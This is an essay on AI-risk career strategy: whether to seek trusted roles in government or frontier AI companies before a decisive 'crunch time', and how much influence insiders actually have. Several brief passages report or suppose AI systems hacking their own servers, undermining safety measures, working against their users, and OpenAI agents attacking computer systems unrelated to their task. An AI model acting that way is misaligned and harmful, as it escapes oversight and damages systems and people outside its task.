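# Positioning yourself for AI crunch time: seeking trusted roles before the decisive years

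## What does the advice say, and who has given it?

Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence advise others to plan their careers around a short future period they call crunch time. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Crunch time is the last months or years before AI systems become powerful enough to settle the outcome, and they think it will matter more than the years before it. They also think that people who already hold trusted jobs when it begins will have far more say than people who arrive later. These jobs are mostly in government bodies that deal with AI and in frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). Positioning means choosing work, skills and relationships now for the influence they may give in crunch time.

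The main reason for expecting the decisive period to be short is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Benjamin Todd, cofounder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that once AI can do this research, each leading company could run the equivalent of roughly ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one. He said that forecasters with good track records put the chance of this starting in 2026 at about 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, gave the end of 2028 as a median estimate for full automation. These judgements come from people who work inside the companies or were already worried about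 them. Todd also plans for a scenario in which progress levels off for decades.

If AI development moved fast, people already on the inside would have an advantage because there would be little time to hire newcomers, brief them and learn to trust them. By then, companies may also keep their strongest systems for internal use, out of reach of outside researchers. Carl Shulman, an influential researcher on the long-run effects of AI, adds that a few extra months for safety work would be worth far more at that stage than earlier.

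### Two meanings of crunch time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, used the phrase "crunch time" in January 2010 to describe the whole present era. Someone had asked whether intelligent people could still justify making art or writing science fiction for a living. Yudkowsky answered that humanity was in the hour before its final exam, and that this crunch time might last a decade or thirty years. He conceded that very few people could live as if that were so, and that he could not.

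Eli Tyre, who also writes about AI risk, borrowed the phrase in 2021 and used "final crunch time" to mean the last few months to few years before transformative AI, rather than the whole century. Readers soon dropped the word "final". Tyre later regretted the term and considered "endgame" instead.

If crunch time means the whole era, there is reason to work hard today and none to wait. Only the narrow sense leaves time to prepare beforehand. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses something close to the narrow sense in an interview with Robert Wiblin. She says crunch time comes when AI starts to automate AI research, and that people should spend the time before it on things that inherently take a long time.

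People have not agreed on how to tell when crunch time starts. One person who replied to Tyre in 2021 asked who would declare it, and worried that arguing over the answer could use up much of the time available. In spring 2026, the podcast host introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) told listeners that crunch time was "arguably here now" and urged anyone still waiting to get involved. If the host is right, most of the time to prepare has passed.

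### From a policy guide to Tyre's list

The advice is older than Tyre's phrase. Miles Brundage gave an early form of it in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published around 2017, when he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He did not know which institutions would matter most for AI policy, so he advised readers to build skills, contacts and experience and to take openings as they came. The goal was to reach "the most influential and relevant position possible". He reasoned that people in higher positions in a government or a major AI company would be more likely to determine policy as AI matured.

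Brundage also expected that implementing long-term AI policy, as opposed to researching it, would not become critical for years, and he thought people without clear credentials might spend that time learning. He wanted people with research experience to consider working on the open questions straight away, because the field had few good proposals to implement. 80,000 Hours now marks the guide as probably out of date, and its list of institutions certainly is. But the guide is still the clearest statement of positioning for influence, the idea of getting into a senior position before the important decisions arrive.

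Tyre was thinking about researchers. He started from a claim he had heard that most work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, will happen in the final years or months, because only then will researchers have systems much like the ones they need to align and be able to test ideas on them quickly. If so, Tyre argued, the main task in 2021 was to equip the people who would do that late work, whether they were the researchers of that time or their successors. He offered his list as a brainstorm.

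The first item on Tyre's list is access. In a single sentence, Tyre wrote that alignment researchers have to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and positioned so that developers can build the researchers' work into the systems they deploy. Tyre did not explain how to reach that position or tell readers to join an AI company, although a job at one is the obvious way to meet both conditions.

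The rest of the list is about being good at the work once there:

- **Practice with a different kind of research.** Tyre pictured a test environment in which researchers could try many AI designs and safety schemes quickly, a second AI that looked for general principles in the results, and a theorem prover to state those principles exactly. He suggested forecasting what late-stage research would look like and rehearsing it.
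- **Knowledge.** Nobody should have to learn machine learning, or the methods for interpreting what goes on inside a model, when crunch time has already begun. Tyre added less obvious subjects with question marks, among them computer security and geopolitics.
- **Research method.** Teams should know how to notice early that a line of work is leading nowhere, and how to find their own blind spots.
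- **Productivity and rest.** Researchers might spend a week or a month each year working with no regard to cost, to find out which expensive forms of help are worth buying later. They should also find out how much rest gives them the best output, which is more than the minimum they can survive on.
- **New tools.** Tyre expected powerful AI tools to arrive perhaps monthly, and thought that some people should make a full-time job of turning them into working methods for everyone else.
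- **Steadiness.** People would need to look at a frightening situation without denial, mania or despair. Tyre did not know how to train for that.

In his reply to Tyre, Kokotajlo also suggested drills. Colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed setting aside a day or a week to act as if some piece of news had just broken, but never did it. In one version, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test and will show it in a week, two journalists want interviews, and there is an emergency meeting that evening. Kokotajlo also proposed "snap drills", in which a team imagines that it must finish its next two months of goals within a week. His favourite idea, which takes less effort, was to sit down from time to time and think through what you would do if a sudden takeoff in AI progress were close. He thought this useful even if none of the imagined events ever happened.

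None of this requires a trusted position, and a researcher at a university could do nearly all of it. Tyre and Kokotajlo were describing preparedness, and access was one part of it.

### Karnofsky's call to vigilance

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave related advice in *Call to Vigilance* (2021), the last in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Essays of that kind usually end by telling readers what to do, but Karnofsky felt unable to because too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm. He instead asked readers to take any "robustly good actions" they could find, and otherwise to put themselves in a better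 position to act when the time came. That could mean learning about AI, policy and national security, moving their careers towards relevant work, and getting to know people who shared their concerns.

Karnofsky argued for preparing because it was unclear what would help, while Tyre believed the important work would come late. These reasons can lead to different advice. Karnofsky's argument gives a person who already knows of something clearly useful to do no reason to put it off.

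Karnofsky later gave more concrete advice in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, which covers safety research and engineering, information security, other roles at AI companies, government and the think tanks that advise it, politics, forecasting, and work that helps other people into useful jobs. He expected the list to change a lot from year to year. He thought it was bad to rush into one of these jobs if it was a mediocre fit, and better, if necessary, to build skills outside AI while waiting for a good fit. He had mixed views on AI company roles outside safety and security, and generally advised against taking one mainly to influence the company.

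Karnofsky said that one of the best ways to help without a full-time job was to serve on the governing or advisory board of an AI company or similar body, though he expected few readers to get the chance. He thought too few people were both prominent enough for companies to consider and well versed in the risks of transformative AI, and he suggested a training programme for potential board members.

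He recommended that readers who were not ready to change careers build up the "financial, psychological and social ability to change jobs later on". He thought this was worth a lot of effort, because most people find it very hard to switch late in a career, however important the reason.

### What Kokotajlo and Shulman have said

After resigning from OpenAI, Kokotajlo returned to the subject with the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, humanity loses control to AI in 2027. The companion piece, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025), recommends policy research and advocacy, technical research, communications and journalism, information security, operations work and beneficial uses of AI. People with other jobs can donate, write or talk to friends. The piece does not generally advise readers to join a company or a government, and it offers positioning only as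 a fallback, suggesting that people who cannot contribute now consider preparing for the possibility that powerful AI arrives after 2027. The team's own median dates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2032.

Kokotajlo's suggestions in 2026 were more specific. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize them, hardware specialists should build devices that countries could use to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and policy people should pursue measures such as chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. Some of this work requires government officials, but it is work to do now.

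Some people also credit the career advice to Shulman. He made the argument about timing at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but he did not tell listeners to seek trusted jobs before crunch time, so that advice is best treated as something others attribute to him. When the interviewer asked how listeners could help, Shulman talked about independent watchdog organisations that test the big companies' models for honesty and bias, and he saw their independence as an enormous advantage. The question was about AI that improves public knowledge and debate, so his answer does not settle what he thinks about careers in general.

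### What positioning asks of a person

The first requirement is a skill that will still be useful if the plan goes wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky said that most people guess wrongly where they will be in ten years, but can find out fairly soon whether they are good at what they are doing. Someone who learns to manage projects well at an ordinary technology firm will also manage them well at an AI company. People heading for AI policy need some technical knowledge too. Brundage suggested that they read roughly three AI papers a week until they can talk competently with researchers.

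The next step is to build a record of good work that other people can see. Karnofsky said that after a year or so in government, a newcomer's colleagues can tell them whether they are moving up or stalling. He also said that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many such people earned their reputations in other fields. Todd recommended that people starting out do a portfolio project, a real piece of work they can show employers.

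Relationships matter partly because employers do not advertise every job. Brundage told readers to go to conferences, talk to AI researchers and contact organisations that had no vacancy listed. Qureshi reports that Todd advises asking people at the organisation one wants to join how to become the best candidate over the next three months. Trust between colleagues takes longer to build. One reply to Tyre suggested that groups of two to four people should form before crunch time, because people who know each other's aims and ways of talking might get much more done together.

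According to the career profile *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, political and government jobs suit people who can maintain many relationships and tolerate a slow bureaucracy. Fellowships and internships offer a way in. Government also adds formal hurdles. In the United States, a security clearance may require citizenship, and an unconventional past can cause trouble in politically sensitive roles. Some of these hurdles take years to overcome and some are outside a person's control, so it makes sense to check them first.

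The advice also includes having savings and being willing to use them. Karnofsky imagined a successful person whose skill suddenly turns out to matter, but only if they join an odd organisation, take a large pay cut and perhaps move house. Most people in that position would say no. Saying yes requires savings, enough friends in the field not to feel lost there, and a readiness to make the change, which Karnofsky thought people probably have to cultivate on purpose. Brundage wanted the same flexibility for political reasons, since a big shift in power is the time to enter or leave government.

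How long this preparation should take depends on the person. A new graduate has much less influence to use today than a senior official, and Todd argues that each should weigh their current influence against how soon the risks may arrive. He also thinks that many people can move into AI work within months. Karnofsky expected someone who excelled in an unrelated field and could switch at any moment to do more good than someone struggling to keep a job that everyone in the movement admired.

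## Is it better to prepare for a later period or to do useful work now?

Someone who prepares for crunch time by spending three years earning trust in a government department, or retraining in machine learning, does less useful work on AI risk in those years than they otherwise could. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how much more they could achieve later than now. People who think the answer is "far more" usually rely on an argument about timing, and Shulman has given one of the fullest versions.

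### Why later time might count for more

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development because he thought a pause would help most when AI is powerful and progress is very fast. He expected both once AI could automate AI research. At that stage, an AI system might hack the servers it runs on or undermine the safety measures around it. Having six months for safety work instead of two, or two years instead of two months, could then make an enormous difference. He also expected much more political will to act by then, because people would have clear evidence of what AI could do.

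An early pause could leave less time for a later one. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain on them, and Shulman thinks a very close race between companies might be the worst situation. He would most like an international agreement that controls the pace of progress when AI is close to fully automating AI research. Failing that, he would prefer the leading company to be far enough ahead to spend six months or a year on safety rather than two months.

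This argument is about pauses and applies only partly to careers. A company can save its lead and a campaigner can save political favours, but nobody can save this year's working hours. A person can only turn them into skills, contacts and reputation, and hope that these will be worth more later. Shulman also wanted people to act in the meantime, in ways that didn't use up the chance of a later pause. He favoured intense work on alignment and efforts to help governments supervise AI companies, and he liked a US executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful new models.

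*Slowing AI*, a short post on the same question, makes a similar point about policy. It argues that gaining time now mostly doesn't make it harder to gain time later, because a policy that slows dangerous AI makes similar policies more likely. The main exception is a leading company's head start, which the company can use up only once. The post also expects more leverage near the end because researchers will have more powerful models, they will know better what the critical systems look like, and governments will be paying attention. But many more people will be trying to influence AI by then, so each may have less influence. The post concludes that crunch time is, roughly speaking, more valuable than the time before it, though how much more is unclear and depends on the goal.

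### Cotra's narrow window

In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra described in detail what people might do with the time. She said that once AI has taken over AI research, progress that would otherwise take ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. AI systems might not be very dangerous at the start of that period but could be beyond anyone's control by the end. In Wiblin's summary of her view, the time between these two points could be a year or less.

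During that window, Cotra wants society to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. AI systems would work on aligning their successors, find and patch security holes before attackers exploit them, improve defences against new diseases, and help people reach compromises. The leading AI companies have similar plans, but none has committed to a particular share of AI labour. Cotra thinks this is where the plan is most likely to fail. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 on safety because its competitors are close behind.

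If Cotra is right, the few people who decide what a company's AI systems work on could have a great deal of influence in a short time. Officials who can press the company to decide differently might too. I know of no better case for positioning, but it needs that period to last long enough for them to act. Cotra says that if AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, people probably would not notice before it was too late. The early systems might also be brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else, or might work against the people using them.

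Even a year may be too short for an organisation that has made no plans. Cotra said that grants at Open Philanthropy, where she then worked, usually started with a fairly junior employee who found an opportunity and convinced a manager, who convinced someone higher up, sometimes through four layers. Spending a billion dollars on AI labour would probably need a different process, and she did not know what it would look like. Someone inside such an organisation could usefully work that out beforehand.

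For the years before crunch time, she recommends slow work that AI will be least able to do once crunch time arrives, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. Another example is getting people used to the idea that the United States and China might agree to slow AI down, which she thinks takes years. Much of this work is useful in its own right, and she was explicit that people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all."

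### Steady impact and bunched impact

A related argument, aimed at people in AI policy, appeared in summer 2026. Ordinary career advice assumes that impact builds up steadily. Someone who does two units of good a year for thirty years does sixty in all, so a few slow years spent on a qualification sacrifice little and bring benefits for decades. On this view, if superintelligence is close, most of a person's lifetime impact may fall in a few short periods whose timing nobody can reliably predict. People should therefore prepare broadly, stay close to where opportunities tend to arise, and stay free to move quickly, as some did when the pandemic arrived in March 2020.

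This supports positioning only if it can be done quickly. If the critical years are the next one to four, a six-year doctorate would end too late. The same argument includes the claims that many AI policy topics are so new that a focused person can read nearly everything on one of them in a few months, and that some people have gone from knowing very little to being leading experts within a year. These examples are encouraging, but they come from people who succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted those who tried and failed.

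The unpredictability is also a reason not to aim for one particular post, because someone who cannot tell when or where a window will open does not know which job will be close to it. The argument came with advice to keep doing useful policy work in the meantime and to reconsider one's plans every few months.

### The trade-off as a formula

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Positioning is the better option if

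(q1 − q0) × V > c × w × T

Here q1 is the chance of having influence in crunch time with positioning, q0 is the chance without it, and V is the value of that influence. The value of a year of present work is w, the share of it that the person gives up is c, and the number of years they spend preparing is T. The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the lost output.

The numbers in the table are invented. They set V at 400 and w at 10.

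| Plan | Chance of influence | Share of present work given up | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years of preparation | rises from 5% to 10% | 0.4 | 20 | 16 |
| Two years of preparation | rises from 5% to 6% | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Four years in a job that is useful in itself | rises from 5% to 7% | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |

The four-year plan in the top row is slightly better than doing useful work now, and the two-year plan is worse even though it is shorter. With a share of 0.4, each year of preparation gives up 4 units, and each extra percentage point in the chance of influence adds 4. Preparation therefore has to raise that chance by at least one percentage point a year to break even. In the bottom row, a much smaller rise is enough because the person keeps doing most of their useful work.

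The result is very sensitive to V, which nobody knows. Someone who put V at 4,000 would need to gain only a tenth of a percentage point a year, a change too small for anyone to detect. A person who imagines a grand enough role can therefore justify almost any career move. V could also be negative if the person ends up doing harm from inside. The share of present work a person gives up is much easier to estimate, and they can lower it by choosing a different job.

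### Where the premises may fail

The formula assumes a single decisive period, but important decisions might come in several bursts, years apart, or people's ability to influence events might shrink gradually as AI takes over more of the decisions. Company researchers and government officials may also face their most important choices at different times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges as varied as new destructive technologies, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and the establishment of norms and laws. I see no reason to expect all of these to become urgent at the same time. Someone who waits for the last important period misses the earlier ones, while someone with a flexible skill may be able to use it in more than one.

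The formula also gives every year of present work the same value, although early work can compound or make it possible to use a later window. For example, from late 2023 Cotra put much of her effort as a grantmaker into funding tests of what AI agents could do, because she wanted early evidence of AI's effects on the world. Her plan for crunch time depends on such evidence, since nobody can redirect AI labour in time without knowing that the window has opened. She sees transparency laws such as New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as serving the same purpose.

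*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, gives a similar account of early policy work. Congress can take several years to act, while AI can go from a toy to something that transforms the world in the same period. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore backed measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which would show what was coming or make it possible to react quickly later. Amodei says these measures are not enough, but they will help officials who have to act quickly in crunch time, and the people who worked on them gained experience and contacts. In work of this kind, people largely prepare for later by doing something useful now.

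Preparation may also finish too late. Suppose the four-year plan from the table has a 30% chance that the decisive window opens and closes near the end of the fourth year, just before the new position comes through. The expected gain falls from 20 to 14 while the loss stays close to 16, so the plan is no longer worthwhile. This risk matters more the longer the preparation takes. It should most worry people who expect crunch time soon, who are also the most likely to find the case for positioning persuasive.

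### When will a person's impact peak?

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution interview published in May 2026, Todd said that the date when AI overtakes people matters less for a career than the years in which one's own work can do the most good. For someone focused on AI, those are probably the years just before and after that date, though slower change could leave important work for another ten or fifteen years. He thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years. A shorter horizon is a reason to put more weight on immediate impact and less on building skills, but not to stop building them.

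Todd gives the example of a year of training that raises a person's productivity by 20%, which he says makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years. That is a little optimistic if the person produces nothing during the training, because they would then need five more years to catch up. Over five years including the training, they would do 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5. But few people stop all useful work while they train, and Todd thinks many can improve by more than 20%. With a 50% improvement, they would catch up two years after the training.

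Todd's approach is safer than counting on getting a particular post, because people who become better at useful work benefit even if crunch time never comes or someone else has the job they wanted when it does.

For people with some experience, the preparation can be short. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* advises them to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, which would mean giving up about 1 unit on the table's scale. People at the start of their careers may be able to learn in an entry-level job or a fellowship, and those who can't get either may need one to three years of preparation.

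### Has crunch time begun?

Clark (2026) thinks the early stages of "the singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, are evidently here. He said so in *Import AI 477* when he published a speech he had given in October to economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting. Clark works for a frontier AI company, which gives him inside knowledge but may also bias him, so it helps to have signs that outsiders can check.

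Cotra named several signs in her interview. She would like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, and how much authority over larger decisions companies are giving it. The clearest sign, though it would come late, would be companies noticing that they are making discoveries faster.

The evidence on code is suggestive. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). That figure doesn't include reviewing code or choosing what to build. Wiblin reviewed this and other evidence in July and found it less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with messy tasks such as managing the staff, suppliers and paperwork of a real shop.

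Stronger evidence of a speed-up came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after their basic training, measured by log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

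*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February, it would take about five or six months to get there from 0.76.

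This is close to the late, clear sign that Cotra had in mind, but the figures do not show how much of the work AI did. More computing power, more staff or a few good human ideas could also have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. That would point to better methods, but either people or AI systems could have found them. The figures also come from one company and cover less than a year of fast progress. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in basic training could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he does not seem to think it has arrived.

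If crunch time starts when AI begins to automate AI research, it has probably begun. The final stretch that worries Cotra most would start when AI does all or nearly all of that research, and none of this evidence shows that it does. For most people, a plan that becomes useful only after four years now looks unwise. Those who already have access have more reason to use it than to seek promotion, and experienced people outside should favour jobs they can get within months or useful work they can do where they are. It might still make sense for a student with little to offer today to train for a year or two, because progress could be slower than the 2026 figures suggest.

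## Does a job inside an AI company give influence when it matters?

A job at a frontier AI company usually gives a person some say over their own work, but is much less certain to give them a say over whether the company slows down, releases a risky model or moves staff to safety work. Most people who defend taking such a job cite the useful work they can do there, while people who take one to position themselves for crunch time usually hope to affect the large decisions.

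### What only a leading company can do

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier. Such a company can make a safety practice so little of a burden that its rivals copy it. It can attract recruits by acting responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave, which helps even if no rival changes anything. A few years earlier, Karnofsky had doubted that any company could do all this and stay competitive. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was managing it, though he warned that this might not last.

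He is married to Anthropic's president and cofounder, so he has a large financial stake in the company. He raised this himself as part of his reasoning. He said non-profits can offer neutrality, but nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, so he gave up less than most people would by joining a company. He did not think everyone who cares about AI safety should follow him.

Karnofsky's account of his own job also shows the limits of an insider's influence. He reports to Anthropic's chief science officer and advises the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI. He wanted the company to have a plan for the danger that a few people might use AI to seize power, and said he hoped to pitch this. Although few employees can be better connected than he is, he still had to persuade other people.

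Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thought the work suited him unusually well, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about. He believed Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought a person can do good work inside a company that is harmful overall.

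Carlsmith listed things that frontier AI companies are in a good position to do, such as setting industry norms, supporting regulation and raising the alarm at the right time. But he was wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing them even if that would cripple its business. This seriously limits what positioning can achieve, because slowing down is likely to hurt a company most in crunch time, when its rivals are close and progress is fast.

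### Ten people in a careless company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a much worse hypothetical employer, a company in a great hurry whose leaders talk about AI risk but do not take seriously the danger of AI systems pursuing their own aims. Only ten employees take that danger seriously. Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit harm from AI systems, thinks these ten could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful about it.

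The ten would have little bargaining power. Shlegeris assumes a company where people can often go ahead with things, and says the ten would have to make it easier for managers to leave them alone than to fire them. Anything they introduced would have to use few resources and cause almost no trouble for colleagues, or the company would drop it. Concerned people outside the company could help by doing research the ten could use.

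The replies to the post dispute how much computing power even this small group could get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. Ten people among roughly 1,000 researchers would be 1%, but the person who had argued for the higher figure expected managers to grant them more than their share because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed 0.3%, because the ten would not need much computing and the company would value their work less than other people's. At a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, these guesses would range from $30 million to $300 million a year. Another reply pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its team for aligning superintelligence, a promise it did not keep.

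Shah thought useful work was possible even with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost all useful work disturbs other people's work, since even getting information means bothering someone. He later allowed a few exceptions, especially work whose results would also be useful to the company. Both sides accepted that it matters who the ten are. Ten safety researchers chosen at random might achieve little, and at least some of the group would need more political skill than is common in the field. Someone preparing for this kind of job should therefore practise getting things done in a large organisation as well as doing research.

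Being shut out altogether would be worse than having a small budget. One reply suggested that managers might see people worried about AI risk as troublemakers and stop hiring them. Once AI could do most of the work, leaders might also run their most advanced project with a small trusted group and tell nobody else. Someone who had spent years earning access could then lose it just as crunch time began. Only being in that group would help, and leaders who feared leaks or objections would probably not choose a known critic.

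The value of one more insider also depends on how many the company already has. Someone in the same discussion who had talked to many people leaving AI companies usually advised them to stay if the company had very few safety staff. That advice did not extend to Anthropic, which already had many people who would try to put reasonable measures in place.

### When insiders have tried to change a decision

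In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky advised against taking a job mainly to influence the company, but added that a valued employee who spoke up could change its leaders' incentives. He saw such influence as something to combine with other useful work. His case for Anthropic is consistent with that, because it rests on what the company's staff produce and publish. Insiders who tried to change large decisions have a mixed record.

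In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, and said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do it, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors soon left the board. At least two of the four had long been concerned about AI risk, and they held about the most powerful position an insider could hope for. They might have done better if they had explained themselves and won over some of the staff first.

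Google's staff had more success in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

Although most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman and only a small minority of Google's signed the letter, both groups had bargaining power because they would have been hard to replace. Recruits have similar power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but worries that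 some candidates may name a practice only to please Anthropic.

This power may not last. If AI systems can do most of the research, researchers' threats to leave will put much less pressure on a company. By crunch time, an employee might hold a more senior position than they do today but have less bargaining power. That is a reason to press for outside inspection, whistleblower protections and other lasting commitments before then.

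People have also gained influence by leaving. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Journalists reported on these agreements in May, and after a public outcry OpenAI ended the practice and let people keep their shares. This changed what former employees could say, but it did not slow OpenAI down. A year later Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, which reached far more people than he could have as an employee, and his time at OpenAI was part of the reason they listened.

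### The events of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a cofounder of Anthropic, so the request came from company leaders as well as junior staff.

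On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on the basic training of models. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

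Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had no senior position and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting. Evidently, a warning can spread without years of positioning.

Other insiders then backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also spoke up. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks this support explains why Coxon's posts reached 28 times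 as many people as an earlier resignation from OpenAI. That is plausible, though the posts had already spread widely within hours.

Four days after Coxon left, his former chief executive called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

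It is hard to say how much of this the insiders caused. Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff statement and linked to it. But he said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the discussion there probably began before Coxon resigned. The staff statement may have helped put the idea on the agenda, and Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing. Neither led to the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, and Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

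In 2025, Karnofsky thought that almost nothing would change if everyone in AI suddenly said what they really believed, and he said it would surprise him if Elon Musk secretly wanted to slow down. In September 2026, both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. A favourable response is easy to give, but evaluators inside a company are a real change, so Karnofsky seems to have been somewhat too pessimistic about speaking openly.

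### Who has the final say?

Very few people have formal control over a frontier AI company. At Anthropic, most of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to directly hold the company's stock.

An employee who disagrees with a large decision has to persuade or pressure the company's leaders or board. A trustee or director has more formal power, but OpenAI's directors found that it can achieve little when staff and investors oppose them.

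In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the speed of AI development to Amodei or the industry. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Even Karnofsky thinks that the risk cannot become truly low without government policy. An insider's influence over a company leader still depends on that leader's interests and judgement.

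### Saving trust for later

Insiders who object to everything may lose their colleagues' patience, their access and eventually their jobs. Staying quiet about smaller problems can therefore seem a sensible way to save their credibility for a decision that matters. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic as a company should choose carefully when to warn of danger, because people will not listen every time.

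But silence can become a habit. Each time, the person has a reason to think the next decision will matter more, and meanwhile they gain seniority, friends and money that they could lose by speaking up. Their colleagues also come to expect agreement. When crunch time comes, they may not recognise the decision they were waiting for, or may no longer want to object to it.

Suppose an employee's objection would do four times as much good in crunch time as it would today. The employee has a 70% chance of still being in the job then, a 60% chance of recognising the moment in time and a 60% chance of then speaking up. Relative to objecting now, the expected value of waiting is 4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 1, so waiting is no better. If years of silence have halved the chance that the employee will speak up, waiting is worth only half as much. These numbers are invented, but a few ordinary doubts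 can cancel even a large advantage from waiting.

The calculation also assumes, often wrongly, that a person can object only once. Someone who raises a well-founded concern and turns out to be right may gain trust. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still leading his team. That was probably easier at Anthropic than at the careless company Shlegeris imagines, where the ten would have to be cautious. Objecting with others also lowers the risk, since a company can hardly fire 1,171 people, most of whom work for its competitors.

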